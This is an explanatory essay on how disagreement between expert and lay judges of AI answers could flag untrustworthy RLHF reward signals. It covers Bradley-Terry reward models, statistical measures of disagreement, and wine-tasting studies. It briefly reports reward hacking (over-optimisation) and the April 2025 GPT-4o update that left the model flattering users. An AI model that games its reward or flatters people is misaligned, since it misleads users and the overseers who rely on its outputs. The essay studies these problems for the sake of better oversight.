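# Disagreement between expert and lay judges as a warning signal for oversight

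## How human judgments become a reward signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. This makes them fluent but does not make their answers helpful, true or safe, so developers add a later stage in which people judge the model's answers. An algorithm then uses a score, called the reward signal, to adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred.

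Many of the people who supply these judgments are lay judges, meaning that they have no training in the subject of the answer they are judging. They include ordinary users and most crowd workers. Expert judges have recognised training or practice in the subject, though whether this makes their judgments reliable needs separate evidence. An expert-lay gap is a systematic difference between the two groups' ratings of the same outputs, larger than random error would produce. A developer can measure this gap without knowing the right answer, which makes it of interest for oversight, the checking of an AI system's outputs by people or by tools acting for them.

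### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good answers that people wrote. This teaches it to follow instructions, but good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

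The second stage therefore requires less of people. They see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, which is called a pairwise comparison. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, one person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The judge chose the second answer, and the label records only that choice. The judge may have known that Zuma had left office, or may simply have liked the longer, more careful reply.

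From many such labels the developer builds a reward model, which predicts the outputs people will prefer. The usual recipe takes a pretrained language model, removes the layer that outputs words, and puts in its place one that outputs a single number, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links those numbers to the choices people make:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

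If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a judge picks A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance rises to about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

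In the third stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, since a model that moves too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about judges.

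### What the formula assumes about judges

Those assumptions are strong. A single number must capture the quality of each answer to a given prompt, and a judge's chance of choosing A over B must depend only on the difference between their numbers. Most importantly, the numbers must be the same for every judge. The formula contains r(A) and r(B) but no term for who is judging, so when two people choose differently, their choices count as noisy measurements of the same underlying scale.

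Liu and colleagues note that real judges differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and a reward model that ignores these differences can be biased. Suppose 80% of the labels come from lay judges, who choose answer A 70% of the time, and 20% come from experts, who choose answer B 90% of the time. A then wins 58% of the pooled comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the best-fitting reward model scores A about 0.32 higher than B. The scores would differ by the same amount if every judge mildly preferred A, choosing it 58% of the time, so the experts' strong preference for B looks like ordinary noise.

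A common repair gives each judge a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

A judge with a high β follows the scale closely, and one with a β near zero chooses almost at random. The repaired formula can therefore represent experts as more accurate than lay judges. But as long as β is positive, both groups tend to favor the same response on every pair, so the formula still cannot represent a pair on which most experts choose B and most lay judges choose A. (A negative β would allow that, but those judges would then tend to favor the wrong response on every pair.) Newer models let reliability vary with the kind of prompt, or fit different reward functions to different groups of people. Liu and colleagues think the harder problem is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, or each person's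 own.

Experts may not share a rating scale with one another either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined expert ratings of AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for one factor, boundaries, was 0.087, which means that about 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters and from noise. Experts disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a safety team would most want reliable labels.

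### Who the judges are

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two early landmark projects from 2022 that chose their judges differently. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened prospective labellers for agreement with their own rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75%, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, without filtering on agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Neither method selects for knowledge of medicine or law.

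Ordinary users also act as judges when they mark a ChatGPT response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company used those ratings as an additional reward signal in the April 2025 GPT-4o update that left the model flattering its users.

Labs have also been buying expertise. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms, including Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help improve models. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of a little over $130 each. These figures indicate the price of expertise and the rough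 scale of the trade, but not how much of any model's reward signal now comes from specialists.

One reason for the spending is that reward models have less left to learn from lay labels. In the survey and position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) writes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. Qualified people willing to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire.

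A growing share of the judging is done by LLM judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people. An LLM judge can compare two answers at a small fraction of the cost of a human judge, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as increasingly delegating the reward to such judges. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the judge applies a written list of principles. Anthropic still trains towards a document of this kind. Its *Transparency Hub* describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at the values in Claude's constitution. But LLM judges have their own biases, and many systems keep some human labels as a reference, so developers still have to decide which humans to ask.

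For mathematics and computer code, developers can often use a program instead of human judgment to check whether an answer is right. These checks don't cover helpfulness, safety or tone, so the reward signal for those qualities still depends on somebody's preference.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for quality, and its errors matter more once a developer trains against it. The score may track quality well on average across the answers that people compared, but training favours the highest-scoring answers, and those the reward model overrates are over-represented among them. The language model also begins to write answers unlike any in the comparison data, and nobody has tested the score on these. Past some point the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation (Liu and colleagues use the more common name, reward hacking).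 The resulting answers can be repetitive, too long or stylistically exaggerated. Gehrmann lists related faults in reward models, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers, length, and style over content, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers can average several reward models to cancel errors peculiar to one of them, but this does not remove an error that all of them learned from the same judges.

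### Whose view should prevail

In a philosophical reading of the RLHF literature, Coyne argues that when experts and lay judges disagree about an output, whether the experts are right depends on what the judges are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, judges stand in for the designers, who have no time to rate everything themselves. Coyne's example is whether a model should sound excited or neutral. There is no fact to discover, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. If professional editors favour the neutral version and most users favour the excited one, the correct rating is the one the designers prefer, and a judge who rates otherwise has made a mistake.

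When judgments serve as evidence, they help the designers find something out. If a model states the dosage of a medicine, the dose is safe or unsafe whatever anyone thinks of it, so a pharmacist's judgment should prevail over that of a lay judge who found the answer clear and reassuring. Extra lay votes will not necessarily help. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majorities, requires each judge to be right more often than wrong. Where lay judges tend to miss a fault, adding more of them makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. But the evidence can also concern what a community believes or values, as when a developer wants to know whether it is offensive to reproduce the swear words in popular songs. A representative sample of the public then provides better evidence than a specialist in linguistics.

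When judges have authority, they decide because of who they are, as a representative sample of the public acting as a sort of "mini-legislature". Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He grants that there is a fact about who won, but holds that refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy, so the public's view should prevail over that of political scientists. One can doubt this example, since refusing to state a settled fact also makes a model less informative, and someone who cares mostly about informativeness would treat the question as a matter of evidence. The general point still holds that on some matters expertise does not entitle a person to more say.

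The meaning of disagreement also depends on the judges' role. Coyne considers agreement between judges a sensible quality check when they are extending the designers' view or reporting facts, but inappropriate when they represent a varied public. Disagreement between experts and lay judges over dosage is therefore a reason to distrust the lay labels, while disagreement over song lyrics may be a reason to distrust the experts' labels.

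Few instructions specify which role judges have. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, their own knowledge or the standards of their community. Helpfulness itself breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Coyne proposes that developers collect separate judgments for separate qualities, each under the role that suits it, but concedes that somebody must still decide how to weigh them. A single overall comparison combines judgments of a medical answer's dose and its bedside manner in one label, so disagreement between expert and lay judges could come from either.

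### The gap as a warning

If a reward model learns one scale from mostly lay judges, and training then optimizes strongly for that scale, the outputs to worry about are those that experts would have judged the opposite way. A gap between expert and lay judgments may therefore mark a place where the reward signal cannot be trusted, though the gap could also come from a difference of taste or from unreliable experts.

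The proposal seems to have no single founding text. It draws on statistical work on disagreement between judges, the study of over-optimisation, arguments like Coyne's about whose judgment counts, and recent work that treats disagreement between LLM judges as a warning. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, an example of this recent work, tested eight LLM judges on citations. Where the judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the label chosen through human adjudication.

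*Judging the Judges* (2026) builds the warning into training. The language model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm reinforces each answer according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Two LLM judges rate each answer, and the method divides the difference between their ratings by the largest difference the scale allows. Ratings of 5 and 2 on a five-point scale give 3/4, or 0.75. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in the group, so that training neither encourages nor discourages the disputed answer. The reasoning is that averaging the 5 and the 2 would give 3.5, which reflects neither judge's assessment.

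This treats the two judges as interchangeable and assumes that, because either could be wrong, it is safest to learn nothing from their disagreement. A gap between expert and lay judges carries more information because it has a direction. If lay judges keep choosing the longer of two legal answers and lawyers keep choosing the shorter, a developer learns that the reward signal may favor length and can check whether the extra text contains errors. This requires both groups to rate the same outputs and the developer to keep their labels separate instead of pooling them into a single result, such as a 58% win for answer A.

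## What a gap between expert and lay judges can mean

A developer who keeps lay and expert labels separate can measure the gap between them but can't tell its cause from its size. The gap could come from random error, an unseen error, a difference in taste, professional convention among the experts, or differences in the questions the two groups answered or the information they had. If the cause is an unseen error, training is rewarding a fault, but neither set of labels is wrong if the groups only differ in taste.

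### Four measures

The reversal rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which experts and lay judges pick opposite winners, with each group's winner usually decided by majority vote. It doesn't reflect differences in the size of the majority. If 60% of lay judges and 95% of experts choose answer B, there is no reversal, even though B has a much larger majority among experts.

The difference in win rates captures that, since 95% minus 60% is 35 points. But win rates added up over many items can hide disagreement. Suppose two models answer 100 prompts, and lay judges prefer model X only on the first 50 while experts prefer it only on the other 50. Model X wins half the time with both groups, so the difference in win rates is zero, but the groups disagree on every prompt, so the reversal rate is 100%.

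Odds ratios compare the groups on a scale that suits reward models. The odds of choosing an answer are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. If lay judges choose answer A 70% of the time and experts choose it 10% of the time, their odds are 2.33 and 0.11, a ratio of 21. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in score between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a ratio of 21 means the groups disagree by ln 21, or about 3 points of reward. Researchers can also calculate how much a feature such as length multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen in each group.

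When judges give scores instead of picking winners, the usual measure of agreement is the correlation between the two panels' average scores. A correlation of 1 means the panels' scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Correlation does not measure differences in severity, so it is still 1 if experts mark every answer two points lower than lay judges do.

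### Correcting for random error

Noise distorts all four measures, and its effect on correlation is the best understood. Each panel's score for an item is partly the panel's settled view and partly random error. The errors add nothing to what the panels have in common, but they spread out each panel's scores, and this lowers the correlation. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines reliability as the share of the variance in a set of scores that does not come from measurement error, and gives the correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

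r_true = r_observed / √(reliability_lay × reliability_expert)

If the observed correlation between lay and expert ratings is 0.30, and their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, correcting for noise means dividing 0.30 by √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49, which gives about 0.61. Panels this noisy would show a correlation of only 0.49 even if their settled views matched perfectly, so much of the apparent gap is noise. A real gap remains, because at 0.61 each panel's settled view accounts for less than 40% of the variance in the other's.

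A panel's reliability depends on its size as well as its members. If single judges have a reliability of ρ, the average of k judges has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The average of fifty lay judges at 0.2 each has a reliability of 0.93, while that of three experts at 0.4 each has only 0.67. Experts are expensive and expert panels tend to be small, so their scores may well be noisier than those of lay panels.

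The correction can also give badly wrong values. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated noisy psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that the formula also assumes the two sets of errors are unrelated. If both panels read the outputs in the same order and grew harsher as they tired, their errors would be related, and the observed correlation could be too high even before the correction.

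Johnson (1950) identified another way the correction can produce too high a correlation. Some estimates of a test's reliability count stable differences between two versions of the test as error. The equivalent mistake with judges is to measure reliability by the agreement between different experts. The three psychiatrists described earlier, who rated AI answers about mental health, had an agreement score of 0.087 on one factor. With that score as the expert reliability, a lay reliability of 0.4 and an observed correlation of 0.20, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 1.07, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Using repeat ratings by the same person avoids the problem, because a psychiatrist who consistently holds an unusual view then counts as reliable.

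Pairwise comparisons also need a noise baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored memories, judges compared the same responses in two sessions. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

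The reversal rate we should expect from 68% repeat agreement depends on how the noise is distributed across pairs. If a judge picks the response they lean towards with the same probability q on every pair, repeat agreement is q² + (1 − q)², and 68% corresponds to q = 0.8. The majorities of two five-person panels with identical leanings would then disagree on about 11% of pairs. But judges who were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would also agree with themselves 68% of the time, and their panels would disagree on 32% of pairs. A measured reversal rate of 20% would therefore be well above the rate expected from random error in the first case, but well below it in the second.

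Random error weakens the reward signal without making it favour worse answers. It pulls choices between two answers towards 50%, so the reward model learns smaller differences between them, but extra labels help it find the right order. If random error causes the gap, expert and lay preferences will be reversed on a different set of pairs when fresh panels judge the same outputs.

### Labels with no preference behind them

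Random error can explain disagreement only if judges have settled views for their answers to scatter around. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no such view. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude, while a preference that a person forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, is called a constructed preference.

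Ghafouri and colleagues report that one judge in the PRISM conversations rated the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, a judge gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded one. When judges rated pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated an identical reply at least 15 points apart, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. Those shares describe only the inconsistent cases, and another reader might sort them differently.

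It is more worrying for a developer that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms judges also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, since a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

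Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the judges were not simply careless, because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and content. They respond to the suggestion that a richer noise model could handle the problem by arguing that the cases need different treatment. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but they say a constructed preference still carries information if the wording is held fixed. They leave open whether removing inconsistent judges produces better reward models.

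If many lay labels are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion on the question, then an expert-lay gap is not a disagreement between two views. Repeating and rewording items would reveal this. Experts should get the same repeated and reworded items, since knowledgeable people can also lack a settled opinion on a question they have never considered.

### Expertise as lower noise

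Some formal work treats an expert as someone who makes fewer random mistakes on certain subjects. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets the reliability parameter β depend on both the judge and the pair of answers being compared. A tax lawyer would have a higher β for two answers about tax than for two about surgery. The expertise problem is deciding which judge to ask about each pair when nobody can observe β directly.

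Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of a task. A learning algorithm used their comparisons to balance a pole on a cart or to make a simulated figure walk. When it chose teachers at random, its average final reward was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The pole results varied widely over the five runs, with standard deviations above 330, so the walking result is firmer. No teacher could reliably judge some comparisons, because the two behaviours fell in different specialities. A pair of answers might cause the same problem if one depends on law and the other on medicine.

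The algorithm was given each teacher's β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede would not be possible with real people. Because β is never negative here, the simulation can represent lay judges who guess when a question is too hard for them, but not those misled by a fluent answer.

### Unseen error

Suppose judges compare two answers about a drug interaction, a polished one that is wrong and a plain one that is right. Lay judges miss the error and pick the polished answer 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the polished answer's score is then higher than the plain answer's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Experts see the error and pick the polished answer only 20% of the time, which makes the difference about −1.39.

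Collecting more lay labels makes the figure of 1.39 more precise but no more accurate. The plain answer overtakes the polished one only when experts supply more than half the labels, so adding a few expert labels doesn't reverse the ranking.

Training then magnifies the difference. In Liu and colleagues' objective, a parameter τ controls how strongly the penalty holds the language model near its starting point. Maximising this objective multiplies the model's original odds of writing one answer instead of the other by exp(reward difference / τ). If the model began equally likely to write either answer, the lay reward makes the wrong answer 16 times as likely as the right one when τ is 0.5, and about a million times as likely when τ is 0.1.

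An independent check, such as running the code or confirming the diagnosis, is the best way to identify an unseen error. When no such check is available, the developer can explain the fault to the lay judges and ask them to choose again. Judges who switch had probably missed the fault, while those who understand it and keep their choice care about something else more. Because people also switch out of deference to experts, a fair test would include some invented faults and count only the additional switching that real faults produce.

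Experts can also miss problems. A cardiologist, for example, may not notice that an explanation for patients relies on a word few patients know.

### Learning from mistaken judges

A rating based on a mistake can still be evidence of what the judge wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when it seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. Their approval was poor evidence of what the hand had done, but good evidence that they wanted it to grasp the ball. A developer who knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

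Lang and Forré turn this idea into a human belief model. Each output has features to varying degrees, and the judge places a value on each feature. The output's real worth to the judge is the sum of these values, each weighted by the degree to which the output has that feature. The judge's rating is the same sum, but weighted by what the judge believes those degrees to be.

In one of their examples, a judge rates four blocks of code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the judge misses it and so sees no vulnerabilities in any of the four. The ratings therefore give no information about how much the judge dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data as well as one that penalises them.

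A fifth block, with a vulnerability the judge notices, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the judge gives 1 to the valid block whose vulnerability they missed and −4 to a valid block whose vulnerability they noticed. Noticing a vulnerability must then lower this judge's rating by 5, so the developer can correct the first block's rating from 1 to −4. But the developer can do this only if they know what the judge missed. A developer who assumed the judge had seen both vulnerabilities would find two equivalent blocks rated 1 and −4, and might well attribute the difference to noise.

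Experts could supply some of that knowledge by marking the faults in each output, while lay judges list the faults they noticed. This would correct the lay judges' factual mistakes without changing their values. Lang and Forré do not test their theory on people, and it assumes that values add up across features and that judges give exact scores. Since nobody can write down another person's beliefs precisely, Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to build an approximate belief model that is broad enough to cover the true one.

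### Difference of taste

Many disagreements between judges involve no hidden fault. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements that they classified by hand, allowing more than one cause per pair, length played a part in 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The judges were not divided into experts and lay people, but the same causes could easily make those groups disagree, since an engineer may want a short technical answer and a beginner a long one with examples.

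A standard reward model's scores do not reflect disagreement among judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority labels from the first dataset. The model gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 79.8% on pairs where judges disagreed and 78.6% on pairs where they agreed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. They prove that when there is hidden context, the formula, with enough data, ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This rule counts how many people prefer an answer but ignores how much it matters to them. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would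 rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their preferences removes this information, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms those who needed it.

When expert and lay judges differ in taste, replacing lay labels with expert ones in the reward signal would swap one group's preferences for another's. Whether to do so depends on which of Coyne's roles the judges have. A developer can identify a difference of taste by changing one visible feature and keeping the content fixed. If lay judges choose the longer version of a correct answer, experts choose the shorter, and each group can accurately describe what the other version offers, then neither group has missed anything and the difference is one of taste.

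### Professional convention

Some expert preferences come from professional habit. Training may teach a lawyer to expect certain phrases, or a scientist to expect a hedge in every conclusion, whether or not these help the reader. These conventions differ from ordinary taste because experts may sincerely present them as a matter of quality. A reward signal built on their labels would then favor the outward signs of professional work, which a language model can imitate without doing the work.

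Training and outlook can strongly shape expert judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers using the same rubric. Some differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, consistently in the same direction. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to culture. Each approach was coherent but incompatible with the others. A lay panel could therefore disagree widely with one of these experts and only slightly with another. Because the study had only three experts, it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

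To test whether experts are judging by convention, a developer can rewrite an answer in the profession's usual style without changing its substance. If the experts' ratings rise sharply but an independent measure of results does not change, they were rewarding the style. Recruiting experts from different schools or countries also helps, because they should all be able to see a fault in the answer but should not all share a local habit. Agreement among experts who trained together is weaker evidence of a fault, since they may have learned the same habit.

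### Different questions, different information

Two groups can also disagree because they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeat ratings by the same judge do not reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still rate consistently.

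Changing only the question can reverse the majority's choice. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people judged 400 pairs, each with an AI-written answer and a real answer from an online platform. They said which answer seemed more human and which they preferred. A pair counted as a reversal when the majority judged one answer more human but preferred the other. Expertise could not explain such a reversal, because the same people judged the same answers on both questions.

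Some preference datasets mix labels that answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe one from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A single reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which question each label answers. Judges can also have different information, as when a doctor rates medical advice with the patient's test results at hand and a lay judge sees only the advice.

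In these cases the reward signal may be based on accurate answers to a question the developer did not mean to ask. Developers can test this by giving both groups the same specific question and the same materials. If the gap closes, better instructions will do more good than more expert judges.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

There is a theoretical reason why all these tests require something beyond the original labels. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Lay judges who pick the polished wrong answer may want accuracy and miss the fault, or may see the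 fault and value polish more.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior does not reveal their goal. A person who pursues a goal sensibly behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring the goal requires normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. The test of explaining the fault relies on a modest assumption of this kind, that a person who switches after learning of an error wanted a correct answer all along.

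Statistical methods for combining labels have a similar problem. Many of them, starting with one from 1979, treat disagreement as a sign of incompetence. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a model of judges' competence that aims to remove noise while keeping genuine disagreement. But nearly all lay judges can share a mistake as consistently as they share a taste, so a method that uses only labels will struggle to tell the two apart.

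### When expert judgment deserves trust

Several of these tests depend on the experts being right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe two conditions that make this likely. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, usually through long practice with good feedback. They agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well.

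Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and researchers later identified the signs they were using. Experts making long-term political forecasts did not meet both conditions, and a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the world being too complex to forecast that far ahead. Feedback can also mislead, as it did for an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he carried the infection between patients on his unwashed hands.

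Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually fractionated, meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud poorly. A review they cite lists psychiatrists, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions with weak records. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues also worked under poor conditions for learning, since the effects of a reply to a distressed person can take months or years to appear. A programmer judging whether code will run has much better conditions for learning, because running the code soon shows whether the judgment was right.

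Confidence and reputation are not substitutes for the two conditions. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak. Professions often identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, but Kahneman and Klein accept this only when there is evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. Their conditions concern intuitive judgment, so they matter less when an expert looks up a dose or checks a proof line by line.

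A doctor may have decades of feedback from patients but none on which AI-written answers turned out well. Clumsy writing can hint at a human writer's ignorance, but a language model's text may be fluent even when it is wrong. Lay judges have long practice at noticing whether they can follow an explanation, though they too can feel that they understand something when they don't. A developer who finds a gap therefore has to ask whether each group has had a chance to learn how to judge the particular thing it is judging.

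## Wine: blind tastings and repeat tests of judges

Wine is well suited to studying gaps between expert and lay judgment because researchers can hide the label and price and so compare trained and untrained tasters on equal terms. They can also test how consistent the trained tasters are by serving them the same wine again without telling them. Checking the ratings independently is much harder, because no measurement can establish how good a wine is.

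### Price and enjoyment

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings that Robin Goldstein, a food and wine critic, organised in the United States in 2007 and 2008. The 506 tasters were unpaid volunteers, and the 523 wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. The tastings were double-blind, so neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before discussing a wine with anyone, each taster answered "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with bad, okay, good or great, coded as 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters, or some 60 people, had wine training such as a sommelier course. They are the expert judges in this study, though such training is a low bar for expertise.

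The blinding matters because being told a wine's price can change the experience of drinking it. In a brain-scanning experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, people tasted wines with different stated prices, though some of the wines were the same. People reported more pleasure when the stated price was higher, and their brain scans also showed more pleasure.

To find out whether the two groups respond differently to price, Goldstein and colleagues fitted this formula:

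rating = a + b × ln(price) + c × expert + d × ln(price) × expert

The variable "expert" is 1 for a trained taster and 0 for anyone else. The logarithm makes a doubling of price count the same at $5 as at $50. The term c allows trained tasters to be harsher or kinder overall, and d allows price to affect their ratings differently. Without d, the formula would force both groups to have the same slope. The estimates give one line for each group:

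untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the logarithm of its price is 2.3 higher. The formula predicts that untrained tasters will rate it 0.11 lower on the three-point range from bad to great, or about four points lower out of 100. Trained tasters should rate it about seven points higher out of 100.

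The difference between the two slopes is statistically significant (p = 0.015), and so is the decline among untrained tasters (p = 0.012). The trained group's own slope is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.095). The data are fairly good evidence that trained people respond to price differently, but they don't settle whether trained people like expensive wine more or are indifferent to price. All the data on trained tasters come from those 60 or so people, so the large number of ratings is less reassuring than it looks.

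Taken literally, the two lines cross at $25.70. The formula predicts that trained tasters will rate wines lower than untrained tasters do below that price, and higher above it. This figure is fragile because it falls among the most expensive tenth of the wines, where the data are thin. When Goldstein and colleagues dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample, the remaining wines cost between $6 and $15, and the estimated crossing point fell to about $12. The gap between how the two groups' ratings changed with price also grew. Just doubling the price now predicted ratings about four points lower from untrained tasters and between five and six points higher from trained ones, so a few expensive bottles are evidently not responsible for the result.

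Price is a poor predictor of whether someone will enjoy a particular glass. Price and training together account for about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding a separate baseline for each taster raises the figure to 18%, so knowing the taster helps predict a rating far more than knowing the price.

Pooling the ratings hides the experts' view here too. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted a single line to all the ratings, ignoring training, its slope was −0.038, close to the untrained group's −0.048. Random error probably doesn't explain why the trained group's slope had the opposite sign, since it would produce that difference only by chance.

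### Telling wines apart and preferring one

A rating can't show whether untrained tasters missed what the trained ones noticed, or noticed it and didn't care for it. Roman Weil, an accounting professor, ran three experiments in the early 2000s that separate these possibilities. Each taster was given three unlabelled glasses, two of one wine and one of another, and had to pick the odd one out. Someone guessing would be right a third of the time. Weil then asked the tasters who chose correctly a second question. In the first two experiments, this was which wine they preferred.

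The first experiment used six pairs of wines that differed only in vintage. The critic Robert Parker had rated one vintage in each pair between "average" and "appalling" and the other between "excellent" and "the finest". According to The Wine Gourd (2016), a blog that reanalysed the results, 593 people took part. They picked the odd glass 41% of the time, and all the improvement over guessing came from one pair of Bordeaux wines. The second experiment paired ordinary wines with the same producers' "reserve" bottlings, which winemakers select and sell at a higher price. In this experiment, 855 tasters picked the odd glass 40% of the time. In both experiments, the tasters who picked correctly were about as likely to prefer the supposedly worse wine as the better one.

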